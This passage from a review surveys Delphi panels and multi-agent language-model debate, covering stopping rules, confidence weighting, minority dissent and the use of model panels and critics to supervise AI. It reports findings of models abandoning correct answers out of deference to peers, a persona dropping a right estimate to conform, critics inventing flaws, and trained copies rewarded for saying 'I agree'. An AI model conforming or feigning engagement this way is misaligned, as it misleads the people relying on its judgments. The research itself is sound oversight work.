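Brookes and colleagues measured agreement, not accuracy, because there is no correct list of what matters to patients and their doctors.

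### Personas and different models

An easy way to try to vary a group of language models is to tell copies of one model to play different characters, or personas. A persona can change how a copy approaches a question, but it adds no knowledge. Models from different developers are trained at least somewhat differently, though they still share many mistakes.

Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, tested both approaches with 23 fairly small open models. To test personas, they compared debates among three copies of a model with and without assigned characters. They also used each model's internal representation of the character descriptions to rank the possible trios from most alike to most varied.

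Giving three copies of a model nearly identical personas lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points on school mathematics, 4.2 on general knowledge and 7.3 on common-sense questions. More varied trios recovered part of the loss, including 2.9 points on general knowledge, so the harm came from using personas at all rather than from their variety. More variety did not make the copies disagree more in their first answers, so it gave them no more to learn from each other. The personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, and ordinary professional roles may do less damage.

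Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and had each team debate for three rounds. They compared the result with a vote over nine independent answers from the same three models, the same number of answers as the debate produced. Voting averaged 89.4% and debate 88.4%, a difference of 1.04 points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61).

In a separate test of ten mixed teams, debate corrected more mistakes than it introduced. Accuracy rose from 84.6% in the first round to 87.2% in the second, then stayed flat through the fifth. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams built from a single model. So debate among different models can be more accurate than their first-round vote and still be less accurate than a vote over as many answers as the debate used.

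The teams' accuracy depended more on how capable their models were than on how much the models differed. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) reports a similar result from two sets of tests. Mixed groups scored 72.9 and 61.9, while the best single-model groups scored 72.9 and 62.6 and the worst scored 63.6 and 29.3. On these figures, a developer who knows which model is best gains nothing from mixing, but one who doesn't know can use it to avoid the worst choice.

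Different models can also converge on the same ideas. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, five models from different families did creative tasks by either debating or voting. Debate raised quality scores from 79.2 to 85.6 in one test and from 78.8 to 84.1 in another. It also made the results of separate sessions more alike, lowering diversity scores from 3.41 to 3.29 and from 2.89 to 2.63.

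### Debates between stronger and weaker models

A mixed group usually contains models of unequal ability, and the weaker ones may mislead the stronger. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested groups of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On its own, GPT-4o-mini was right on 74.8% of common-sense questions, 82.6% of general-knowledge questions (MMLU) and 93.2% of school mathematics problems (GSM8K). Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%, with Llama in between.

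The table shows the accuracy of each mixed group's vote before and after two rounds of debate. Each figure is an average over five samples of 100 questions, with a standard error of up to about four points.

| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8% → 74.0% | 82.6% → 81.0% | 93.6% → 94.6% |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
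| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2% → 64.4% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 88.4% → 92.8% |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4% → 59.4% | 65.8% → 58.8% | 90.2% → 87.8% |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4% → 46.8% | 40.0% → 28.0% | 61.0% → 64.8% |
| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Debate lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons and raised it in 9, across ten groups that included three made up of a single model. It lowered accuracy on common sense in all ten. Wynn and colleagues stress that accuracy fell even when strong models outnumbered weak ones. Their evidence for this is thin, because the groups with two copies of GPT-4o-mini lost at most 2.2 points, which could be chance. The large losses came in groups dominated by Llama and Mistral.

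Unequal ability can't be the only cause of the losses, since a group of three Mistral copies lost 9.2 points on general knowledge. The most varied group, with one of each model, gained on two of the three tests. But only one mixed group scored higher than GPT-4o-mini alone on any test, and it led by just 1.4 points in mathematics.

Across the runs, individual models changed more answers from right to wrong than the reverse. In one math problem, GPT-4o-mini had correctly calculated a one-in-four chance that two rolls of a die would both be even. After reading the other models' answers, it treated the second roll as if the first had used up one of the even numbers, and got the problem wrong. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training models to please users also makes them defer to each other.

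Accuracy depends on the number of harmful changes, but that number does not by itself show that models find wrong answers more convincing. A model that starts out right on 75% of questions could be twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one and still lose more correct answers than it gains. The experiment also had no condition in which models revised their answers alone, so some of these answers might have changed without debate.

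Ferreira and colleagues found the opposite, with corrections outnumbering new mistakes. They used a different, larger set of models and took measurement precautions that can affect the result. They scored the last answer in each response, because a debating model often quotes its peers before concluding, and a program that takes the first answer it finds may score the wrong one. They also found that long debates exceeded some models' input limits without warning. Fixing this alone turned debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting into a tie.

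### Varied first answers and confidence as a weight

Zhu and colleagues tried to improve debate between copies of one model without adding other models. They changed the answers the copies start from and how the copies use each other's answers.

To vary the starting answers, the researchers sampled ten answers and kept five, choosing as many different ones as possible. Raising the temperature had not worked because it mostly changed the wording, and Qwen often gave the same answer in Chinese or Korean. The selection raised the share of debates that began with at least one right answer from 79.2% to 91.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 74.2% to 90.3% for Llama 3.1 8B.

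If nine of the ten answers share one mistake and the tenth is right, a random five will include the right answer half the time, while the selection always includes it. But if seven are right and the other three are all different, the selection keeps all three wrong answers and only two of the right ones, so the right answer's share falls from 70% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues' proof that variety helps assumes that groups with more distinct answers are at least as likely to succeed. In their ordinary debates, the link between variety and gains from debate was real but explained less than 0.5% of the differences.

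Varied answers change where a debate starts but leave the constant-accuracy (martingale) result in place. Confidence can break it. In the counting model, Zhu and colleagues let each answer add its stated confidence to the count instead of one. If a copy has a count of *a* for the right answer out of a total of *s*, its new chance of being right is

(*a* + *R*) / (*s* + *T*)

where *R* is the total confidence attached to right answers and *T* is the total attached to all answers.

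Suppose 60% of answers are right, with an average confidence of 0.8, and wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.6. Right answers then account for 67% of the total confidence (0.48 out of 0.72). This is more than 60%, so each exchange makes the copies more accurate on average. If right and wrong answers came with equal confidence, the share would stay at 60% and expected accuracy would not change. If the two confidence figures were swapped, the share would drop to 53% and debate would make the copies less accurate.

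A real model does not add up counts, so Zhu and colleagues trained the copies to use confidence. Each copy rated its answer from 0 to 10, and the training rewarded high ratings on right answers and low ratings on wrong ones. Further training rewarded the copies for answering correctly after reading the others' responses and ratings. At first the copies learned to skip the discussion and output only an answer. To prevent this, the researchers rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "convinced", which may teach the copies to sound engaged more than to consider each other's responses.

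The table averages accuracy over six sets of questions. Ordinary debate lasted five rounds.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 71.4% | 65.4% |
| First-round vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Debate from varied answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
| Varied answers, trained without confidence | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained to use confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Varied answers and confidence | 76.0% | 70.8% |

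With both changes, each model beat its first-round vote by about two points. Much of this gain came from using confidence, since copies trained to choose among answers without it did less well. Accuracy also rose on two sets of questions that the copies had not trained on. Llama's accuracy went from 29.0% to 35.2% on one of these sets, which covers graduate-level science.

However, the first-round vote is a weak baseline. It used five answers from an untrained model, while the improved debate began by drawing ten answers and used a trained model. Zhu and colleagues also did not test a confidence-weighted vote over the first answers. If a model's confidence shows which answers are right, a program can use it to weight the vote without any debate, so the debate needs to beat that weighted vote too.

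*Remember and Reweight* (2026) applies confidence to a different problem, the pull of a majority. If each of the *m* agents in a majority has a weight of α and all others have a weight of 1, the majority has the influence of α*m* agents. Four agreeing copies with a weight of 0.5 each would count as two. This discount seems sensible when copies make correlated errors, but it depends on the copies being unsure when they are wrong together. It also weakens majorities that are right.

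### How well stated confidence tracks accuracy

A model's confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives an 80% chance turn out to be right. Weighting answers by confidence can work even when calibration is poor, as long as right answers get noticeably more confidence than wrong ones. If every model multiplied its confidence by 1.2, the figures above would become 0.96 and 0.72, and right answers would still carry 67% of the total weight. With averages of 0.98 and 0.96, right answers would carry only 60.5%, and weighting would have almost no effect.

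*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, the size used in many debate experiments, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

One way to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is to pick one of each at random and check how often the right one has the higher confidence. Guessing would give 50%. Before training, Zhu and colleagues' models scored 58% (Qwen) and 64% (Llama) on hard questions. Training raised both to about 75%. The score was higher still, about 85%, when confidence was measured by how often a model repeated an answer when sampled again. An ordinary vote over repeated samples already uses that information.

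Debate itself does little to make confidence more informative. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) reports that when copies of one model debated whether a source supported a claim, the same measure rose only from 53.5% in the first round to 60.6% in the second. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with being right. Answers with a confidence of 0.9 or more were right about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for answers with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.7, so high confidence was a poor reason for one copy to defer to another.

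Some earlier methods instruct debaters to defer in this way. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) includes a prompt that tells debaters to pay special attention to each other's confidence scores because the scores reflect reliability, which is good advice only if the scores do reflect it.

Larger models give more useful ratings, but they are still too confident on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were underconfident on easy science and reading questions and overconfident on logic puzzles.

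The researchers varied difficulty without changing the subject by asking the models to guess the age at which someone would die and to state the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For the narrowest range, the models gave an average chance of 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. Models trained to reason at length had a much lower average calibration error on this test, at 3.7 percentage points against 15.0 for the others. Confidence is therefore least reliable on hard questions, where a group has the most errors to correct.

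Confidence is also hard to compare between models, because one model may be right less often when it states 90% than another is when it states 70%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and guessing at random while always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

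Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, which nearly always gave a confidence of either about 25% or more than 80%. In a mixed group, such a model would often outweigh more cautious members that were more likely to be right. Newer models' confidence was not reliably more trustworthy.

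One remedy is to adjust each model's confidence before combining the votes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes ReConcile, which converts different models' stated confidence to a common scale and chooses the answer with the highest total confidence. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where it states 95% confidence, its vote can then count for less. ReConcile also passes the reasoning of confident models to those that disagree.

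Such an adjustment needs questions with known answers that are about as hard as the real ones. Even a strong model's confidence can be far off at the edge of its ability. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open geometry problems that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate that chance for each. After they excluded unclear and already solved problems, 87 remained. The model's average estimate was 61.7%, but it solved nine (10.3%).

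The estimates still helped to rank the problems. A solved problem had a higher estimate than an unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. With only nine successes, some of them closely related, the size of this advantage is uncertain. The model was also predicting whether it would find a proof, which differs from judging an answer it has already given. But someone deciding which problems the model should work on could use its ranking and ignore the percentages.

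## When to stop and how to treat remaining disagreement

A panel can keep revising as long as it is asked to, so the organiser needs a rule for when to stop. That rule affects how much agreement the panel reports and can also affect its answer.

### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance. Everyone then knows how much work to expect, and the organiser can't extend the exercise until the panel produces a welcome result. But the last round may come while people are still changing their answers, or long after they have stopped making useful changes.

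With an agreement threshold, the organiser stops once a set share of the panel, such as 80%, gives the same answer. With a stability rule, the organiser stops when the answers barely change between rounds, even if the panel is still divided. The organiser can also skip the exchange on questions where the first answers agree and apply one of these rules to the rest.

Suppose 20 panellists answer a yes-or-no question, and the number who say yes over five rounds is 12, 14, 16, 17 and 17.

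| Rule | Last round | Share saying yes |
|---|---|---|
| Two rounds, fixed in advance | 2 | 70% |
| Stop at 80% agreement | 3 | 80% |
| Stop when two rounds match | 5 | 85% |
| Skip the exchange if 80% agree at first | The exchange goes ahead | 60% before it |

If the right answer is no, eight panellists started out right, and the threshold rule declares a consensus as soon as four of them have switched to yes. The counts would be the same if the right answer were yes. Real panels also converge on wrong answers. Sackman describes a Delphi exercise on the 1952 US presidential election in which seven panellists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson, who lost to Dwight Eisenhower.

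The same level of agreement can be strong or weak evidence, depending on how the panel reached it. If five independent answerers are each right with probability 0.6 and the agreement threshold is four out of five, their first answers meet it on 42% of questions, and the majority is right on 79% of those. The other questions start with a three-to-two split. If one member of the minority then joins the majority, the panel also meets the threshold on these questions, but the majority is right on only 60% of them. An organiser who records only the final count can't distinguish the two cases.

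A stability rule has the advantage of letting a panel finish divided. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) describes it as part of the classic procedure, in which the organiser repeats the questionnaire until it no longer changes opinions much. The rule needs at least one extra round to confirm that the answers have settled. Stable totals can also mislead, because three panellists may have switched to yes while three others switched to no.

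### How health researchers define consensus

Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies published between 2018 and 2021. Of these, 30% stopped after a fixed number of rounds, 23% when they reached consensus and 9% when responses were stable, with some studies using more than one rule. The reason for stopping was unclear in 46%. Just over half of the studies ran three rounds, about a third ran two, and one ran eight.

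Most of the studies (81%) defined consensus as a percentage of panellists who agree. The usual cut-offs were 70%, 75% and 80%, but they ranged from 40% to 100%. Studies also differed in what they counted as agreement. For example, if 20 panellists rate a treatment from 1 to 5, and nine give it a 5, six a 4 and the rest 3 or less, agreement is 45% when only the top rating counts and 75% when the top two count. Even the higher figure would miss an 80% cut-off.

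The length of the scale can also change the result. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of 3-point, 5-point and 9-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off. The 9-point scale produced the most consensus and the 5-point scale the least, although the scales also differed in how many points counted as agreement.

An organiser who chooses the cut-off after seeing the ratings can pick one that produces a consensus. Only 36% of the studies reported setting their definition of consensus in advance, and 61% did not report when they set it. These figures come from the better-documented studies, because Schifano and Niederberger excluded 194 others whose reports did not make clear how the researchers had defined consensus or whether they had run a Delphi study at all.

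Panels can also reach an agreement threshold by losing members. Among panels that did not grow, the last round had on average 19% fewer members than the first. If 13 of 20 panellists support a statement, agreement is 65%. If four of the seven opponents then drop out, it rises to 81% without anyone changing their mind. The review does not show how many of those who leave are dissenters, because most studies don't examine why people drop out.

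Telling panellists how close they are to a consensus may affect their answers. Schifano and Niederberger cite an experiment by Barrios and colleagues in which panellists were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement. They also suggest that some panellists go along with the majority just to end the survey. If the survey stops once agreement reaches a threshold, panellists who are tired of it have a reason to agree.

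### Sackman's charge and the replies

Sackman accused Delphi of producing "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". He argued that feedback changes each question, because second-round panellists respond to the group's median as well as to the original wording. Their answers may therefore move closer together only because they all saw the same median.

His most striking evidence came from a 1938 study by McGregor, who asked people to predict the next year's membership of the US Communist Party. One group of 246 people answered first without any information, then again after seeing past membership figures that McGregor had multiplied by five. Another 376 saw the correct figures, including 35,100 for the latest year.

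| Information given | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct past figures | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| Past figures multiplied by five | 160,000 to 180,000 |

Of the people who saw the false figures, 76% gave an answer between 150,000 and 200,000. An organiser who counted that range as one answer and used a 75% threshold would have declared a consensus on a figure about five times too high. But the experiment is only a rough parallel to Delphi, because people have better reason to trust what look like past membership records than the median of other people's guesses. They may therefore resist a wrong median more.

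Sackman also complained that Delphi collects snap judgments. As a panellist in one study, he answered 207 items in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each, and told its director he had no confidence in his answers. But more time doesn't always help. When Dalkey varied how long students had to answer almanac questions, their errors were smallest at about 30 seconds and larger at one or two minutes. He warned that this might not apply to harder problems, such as forecasting a new technology, which were the kind Sackman was concerned about.

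Sackman's critique of Delphi provoked a whole issue of responses in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1975. According to OBrien, Helmer called it a "singularly vituperative attack" based almost entirely on misconception, but admitted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed more research. Twiss held that Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be entirely dismissed, partly because RAND had published them. OBrien's own review concluded that Delphi's validity was still not established after 25 years.

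Twiss had a point, since Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies but did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. Sackman himself described his claim that most Delphi results are probably unreliable as "suggested, but not proven". RAND's own data support part of Sackman's charge, because the median pulled students' answers much more strongly than the truth did. But his account leaves out that the truth also had some pull.

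The charge also applies more to some versions of Delphi than to others. Dalkey's version takes the median of the final answers and doesn't require anyone to agree. A version in which the organiser keeps sending the majority's view back until 80% of the panel accepts it is much closer to what Sackman described.

### When revision makes a good answer worse

Dalkey's groups usually improved a little in the second round. The larger a group's initial error, the more its median moved towards the truth, but medians that were already very accurate moved away from it on average.

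Part of this is arithmetic, because any change to a median that is exactly right makes it worse. The result therefore doesn't show that feedback persuades good groups to abandon sound reasoning. Still, an organiser who could identify the accurate answers in advance would do better to skip the second round for those questions, as Dalkey suggested.

He found that the spread of the first answers and the group's average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, could help identify them without an answer key. Individual confidence ratings were little use for picking out the better-informed students, but the average rating for a question was a fairly good guide to the group's error on it. The group's median was typically off by a factor of about 1.15 when the first answers were closest together and average confidence was 3 or more, and by a factor of about 3 when the spread was widest and average confidence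 was between 2.5 and 3.

This supports skipping the exchange when the first answers agree, especially if the group is also confident. The evidence is limited because the most accurate category had only 15 questions and Dalkey did not later test the rule. On the few questions where average confidence was high but the answers were very widely spread, the median was off by a factor of nearly 5.

RAND's experiments also suggest stopping early. In one group that received feedback before both its second and third rounds, the third round improved five medians and made four worse, a smaller net gain than in the second. In the earlier four-round exercise, the answers were most accurate in the second round. These samples are small, but they give no reason to expect much from a third round.

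### How many rounds language models need

Longer debates also lowered average accuracy in *Debate or Vote*. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment*, Ki, Rudinger and colleagues (2025) tested different numbers of rounds in debates between two different models. The models read about 2,600 short stories set in 75 countries, each with the relevant social rule, and judged whether a character's behaviour was socially acceptable there (yes, no or neither). After answering, each model commented on the other's answer and then made a final decision. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2 27B, read the debate and decided.

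The table shows the results for Llama-3 8B and Gemma-2 9B with one to five exchanges of comments.

| Exchanges | Final answer | Llama-3 | Gemma-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.7% | 66.5% | 76.7% |
| 2 | 79.3% | 61.4% | 76.3% |
| 3 | 79.5% | 63.7% | 77.9% |
| 4 | 78.5% | 64.6% | 77.7% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 63.1% | 78.1% |

One exchange did best, but it beat three or five exchanges by only about five stories. Ki and colleagues had also chosen this pair because it did so well with one exchange, which favours that setting. Still, the extra exchanges brought no visible gain to justify the added computation.

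In the longer debates, Gemma-2 became slightly more accurate and Llama-3 became less accurate. Ki and colleagues attribute Llama-3's decline mainly to debates in which it got stuck repeating itself. After three rounds of self-revision alone, Llama-3 reached 68.9%, higher than in a debate of any length, while Gemma-2 reached only 74.6%. A single stopping point for the whole group may therefore come too late for one model and too early for another.

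A user with access to the larger model may not need the debate. Gemma-2 27B scored 79.2% by itself and 80.1% after reviewing its own answer, slightly more than the debate achieved at any length.

### Debating only the disputed questions

Ki and colleagues tested 21 pairs of models and found debate most valuable when the first answers differed. Developers can therefore let models exchange answers only on disputed questions. Hao and colleagues did this with five copies of GPT-4o, which exchanged answers on only 1,040 of 4,900 questions.

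Exchanging answers and rationales took roughly 16,600 extra tokens per disputed question, nearly five times as many as an average first round, and the resulting vote was no more accurate than the vote after self-revision. Restricting debate to disputed questions saves tokens, but it doesn't make debate better than alternatives that use fewer.

Agreement among the copies' first answers was a useful guide to accuracy. The reported totals imply that unanimous first answers were right about 86% of the time, compared with 37% for individual answers on the disputed questions. But they also imply that nearly half of the group's wrong votes were unanimous from the start. A rule that skips agreed questions will leave those errors in place. An exchange would be unlikely to correct many of them anyway, because the copies all start with the same answer. A check by a different model, a person or a program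 is more likely to correct them.

A stricter rule would allow debate only when all the first answers differ, since Hu and colleagues found little risk of damage in that case. In their experiment with Llama, that rule would have missed most of the answers that debate corrected.

### Overturning the majority

When a group is still divided after its last round, it usually adopts the majority's answer. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) tries to predict when the minority is right instead. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six standard tests and debated each for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of these, about one in four.

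The researchers trained a small statistical model, built from decision trees, to estimate the chance that the dissenter is right. It uses 22 signals from the record of the debate:

- Ten describe how the models argued, such as whether the dissenter held its position throughout, which side brought new arguments and how often each side's reasoning won endorsement.
- Four describe the votes, such as how many different answers the models gave at first.
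- Eight come from GPT-4o, which reads the debate and rates the reasoning without seeing the right answer. For example, it notes whether the dissenter has found a mistake and whether anyone switched without a substantive reason.

The system overturned 48 majority answers, and 39 of those reversals (81%) were correct. This raised accuracy from 74.3% to about 76%. The system was cautious and recovered only 22% of the correct answers that had been outvoted. It did best on school mathematics, where all 11 reversals were correct. On a test covering science, technology and mathematics subjects, 16 of 23 were correct.

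GPT-4o did much worse when it read the same debates and chose a side itself. It overturned 70 majorities correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. He and colleagues think this happened because GPT-4o shares the debaters' blind spots. It may also have overturned majorities too readily. Doing so raises accuracy only if more than half of the reversals are correct.

The 1.7-point gain is probably an overestimate. He and colleagues chose a separate cut-off for each test, using the same predictions they then used to measure the gain. With a single cut-off for all six tests, also chosen with hindsight, the gain was 1.1 points. Setting the cut-offs also requires debates on similar questions with known answers. The system was compared with a vote taken after two rounds of debate, so the result doesn't show whether it would beat a vote on the first answers.

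The system needs only modest extra computation, because the statistical model is small and GPT-4o processes only the debates that end in a split. Without GPT-4o's eight signals, the system still made 32 correct reversals and 7 wrong ones.

The measure used by He and colleagues gives a wrong reversal the same weight as a missed correction, though the two may not be equally harmful in practice. For example, if a hospital had already checked the majority's answer against its guidelines, replacing it with a wrong one could be much worse than leaving an error in place. The 39 correct reversals outweigh the 9 wrong ones only if a wrong reversal does less than about 4.3 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

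### What the remaining disagreement tells a decision-maker

A single consensus answer can hide differences that matter to a decision. Suppose the five experts on one panel predict that a technology will arrive in 2038, 2039, 2040, 2041 and 2042, and those on another predict 2030, 2031, 2040, 2049 and 2050. Both medians are 2040. A company whose equipment would be obsolete if the technology arrived before 2035 has little reason to worry based on the first panel's forecasts, but two of the five experts on the second panel expect the technology to arrive before then.

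Reporting the middle half of the answers helps, but Sackman objected that it leaves out half the panel, including the people who disagree most. A rare but serious risk may appear only in their answers. Suppose nine engineers estimate a 1% chance that a dam will fail, and one estimates 30%. A failure would cost $50 million, and a $1 million repair would prevent it. At the median risk of 1%, the expected loss is $500,000, so the repair isn't worth its price. If all ten estimates deserve equal weight, the average risk is 3.9% and the expected loss is $1.95 million, so the repair is worth its price.

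The tenth engineer may be wrong, but a minority report that includes reasons lets the decision-maker check. If the engineer is worried about a crack in one gate, someone can inspect the gate before anyone pays for the repair. With a report that includes only the fact that 90% of the panel considers the dam safe, the decision-maker wouldn't know what to inspect.

In *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned*, Nasa, Schultz and Battaglini (2026) similarly argue that when a medical Delphi panel repeatedly fails to agree on an item, the disagreement often shows where clinical evidence is weak and research is most needed. They want researchers to report such items as rigorously as those that reach consensus. They are recommending good practice and did not test how often weak evidence causes persistent disagreement. Panellists may also disagree because they understood a vague question differently,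 so an organiser should ask how they read it before concluding that the evidence is uncertain.

A dissenting answer should worry a decision-maker more on some types of question than on others. In He and colleagues' debates, the lone dissenter was right in 47% of the splits on one common-sense test but only 14% of those on a test of what pronouns refer to. On the common-sense test, the majority's answer was barely more likely to be right than the dissenter's.

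Unanimity after a debate may not be reassuring either. Each pronoun question has only two possible answers, so He and colleagues' counts show how often the majority was right with and without a dissenter. It was right on 129 of the 150 questions that ended in a split (86%), and their overall accuracy figure implies that unanimous groups were right on about 152 of the other 182 (84%). Final unanimity was therefore no better a sign of accuracy than a two-to-one vote. The first answers may have been more informative, but the published counts don't include them.

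An organiser can preserve that information by publishing the first and last distributions side by side, along with how many people dropped out and what they had answered. If a panel moved from 60% agreement to 85%, the reader can ask what changed people's minds. A new fact or a correction to someone's arithmetic is a good reason to trust the later figure. If the panellists saw only the majority's answer, the 60% better indicates how much independent support that answer has.

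## Critique in rounds as a way to supervise AI systems

A supervisor without an answer key can use critique in several ways. She can have a panel of models exchange views and use their joint verdict as a grade, a risk estimate or a training label. She can have a critic point out flaws in an AI system's work, then decide for herself. Or she can hold a judged debate, in which two systems argue against each other and she picks the winner.

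Agreement matters most when a supervisor relies on a panel, because she uses only the joint verdict and nothing later in the procedure corrects it. In a judged debate, only one side can win, so a debater gains nothing by giving in to its opponent. The question there is whether the argument helps the judge find the truth.

### Delphi panels of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces both the experts and the organiser of a Delphi study with language models to estimate risks that nobody can measure directly, such as the chance that an attacker with access to a given AI system could write working malware. The panel consists of five copies of a model, which receive the same evidence but different personas, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Each separately gives an estimate and a rationale. Another model, the mediator, summarises the estimates, the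 main arguments for higher and lower values, and the points of disagreement, without attributing any of them to a panellist. The panellists then revise their estimates, and a program takes the mean or median.

To check the estimates, Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on similar quantities with known values, the success rates of AI agents on three sets of cybersecurity tasks. They hid one success rate at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others. Panels of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 points for using the average of the other rates. The correlation between the panels' estimates and the true rates was at least 0.91 on every set. It disappeared on two of the sets when the researchers hid the names of the agents and the tasks, so the panels were using what they knew about the agents and not just patterns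 in the numbers.

These checks used only one round, so they show that a panel can estimate such rates but not that feedback improves its estimates. Lorenz and Fritz ran two rounds only when they repeated three studies of human experts, on malware, ransomware and rising sea levels, where the true values are unknown. In the malware study, GPT-5.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 5.0 points, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6.

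Feedback made the panellists' answers more alike. In the ransomware study, the difference between personas running on the same model fell from 2.4 points to 0.5 after the mediator's summary. The difference between the same persona running on different models fell only from 4.8 points to 4.4, because the two models sat on separate panels. A supervisor with only one panel would therefore see near-unanimity on questions where another model would have given a noticeably different answer. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first-round answers and by the disagreement between models.

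One question from the ransomware study shows how a second round can do harm. The panellists estimated the average ransom using evidence that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay an average of $550,000. The question was ambiguous, but the human experts had taken it to mean the average among those who pay. Four of the five Claude personas started from about $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth read the question as the human experts had and answered $575,000. The mediator reported a mean of $254,000 and noted that one expert's estimate was much higher than the rest. The fifth persona then cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining that it was an outlier and should moderate its answer.

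GPT-5.1's panel had the same four-to-one split, but its dissenter kept its estimate and suggested that the others had confused the size of a payment with the chance of one. When the researchers reworded the question, all ten personas' first estimates were within 6% of $550,000. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often feedback removes a correct answer. The problem with the question was visible in the first-round answers and the reasoning behind them, but someone who read only Claude's final answers would have missed it.

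Bertolotti and Mari (2025), in *An LLM-Based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution*, had earlier used GPT-4o-mini for every role in a panel on the future of generative AI. The panel ran for five rounds whether or not it agreed, and each round produced new questions. Bertolotti and Mari considered the bandwagon effect negligible because simulated experts don't have stronger or weaker personalities. The Claude persona that moderated its answer is a counterexample, as are the copies of GPT-4o that adopted their peers' answers in Hao and colleagues' experiment. Bertolotti and Mari repeated their study three times to see whether the results were similar but did not examine whether the consensus was valid.

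### A simulated panel in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument that an AI system is not capable enough to create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The researchers propose using a Delphi panel of language models to estimate the probability that each of the argument's basic claims is true. They consider such a panel easier to reproduce than human experts' judgments and potentially more transparent, and they think the idea deserves further investigation.

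Reproducibility is useful to an outside reviewer, but a panel can make the same mistake every time. Small mistakes also add up when a conclusion depends on several claims. For a fragment of the safety case with seven independent components, Barrett and colleagues calculated that 95% confidence in the whole requires 99.3% confidence in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If a panel reports 99.3% for each component when 98% would be correct, the correct figure for the whole is only 87%. The panels in *Scalable Delphi* had average errors more than three times as large as that 1.3-point difference on questions with known answers.

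Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can reach such high confidence in each component, especially for claims about future events. They suggest that several independent arguments for the same claim might help. They also recommend that people outside the company look for flaws in the safety case, a task that does not depend on critics reaching agreement.

### Critics who leave the decision to someone else

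A critic can help a supervisor who doesn't trust its verdict, as long as she can check its objections. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites work from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code. The critics also sometimes invented problems, so people still had to check the critiques.

Elasky and colleagues tested critics with weaker models as judges. A stronger model, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. A second copy of the stronger model, the critic, agreed or disagreed, and the judge decided whether the answer was right. In the comparison condition, consultancy, the proposer argued without a critic. The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and wrong ones, so a judge that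 accepts everything scores poorly.

The table shows how much the critic improved this score and how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

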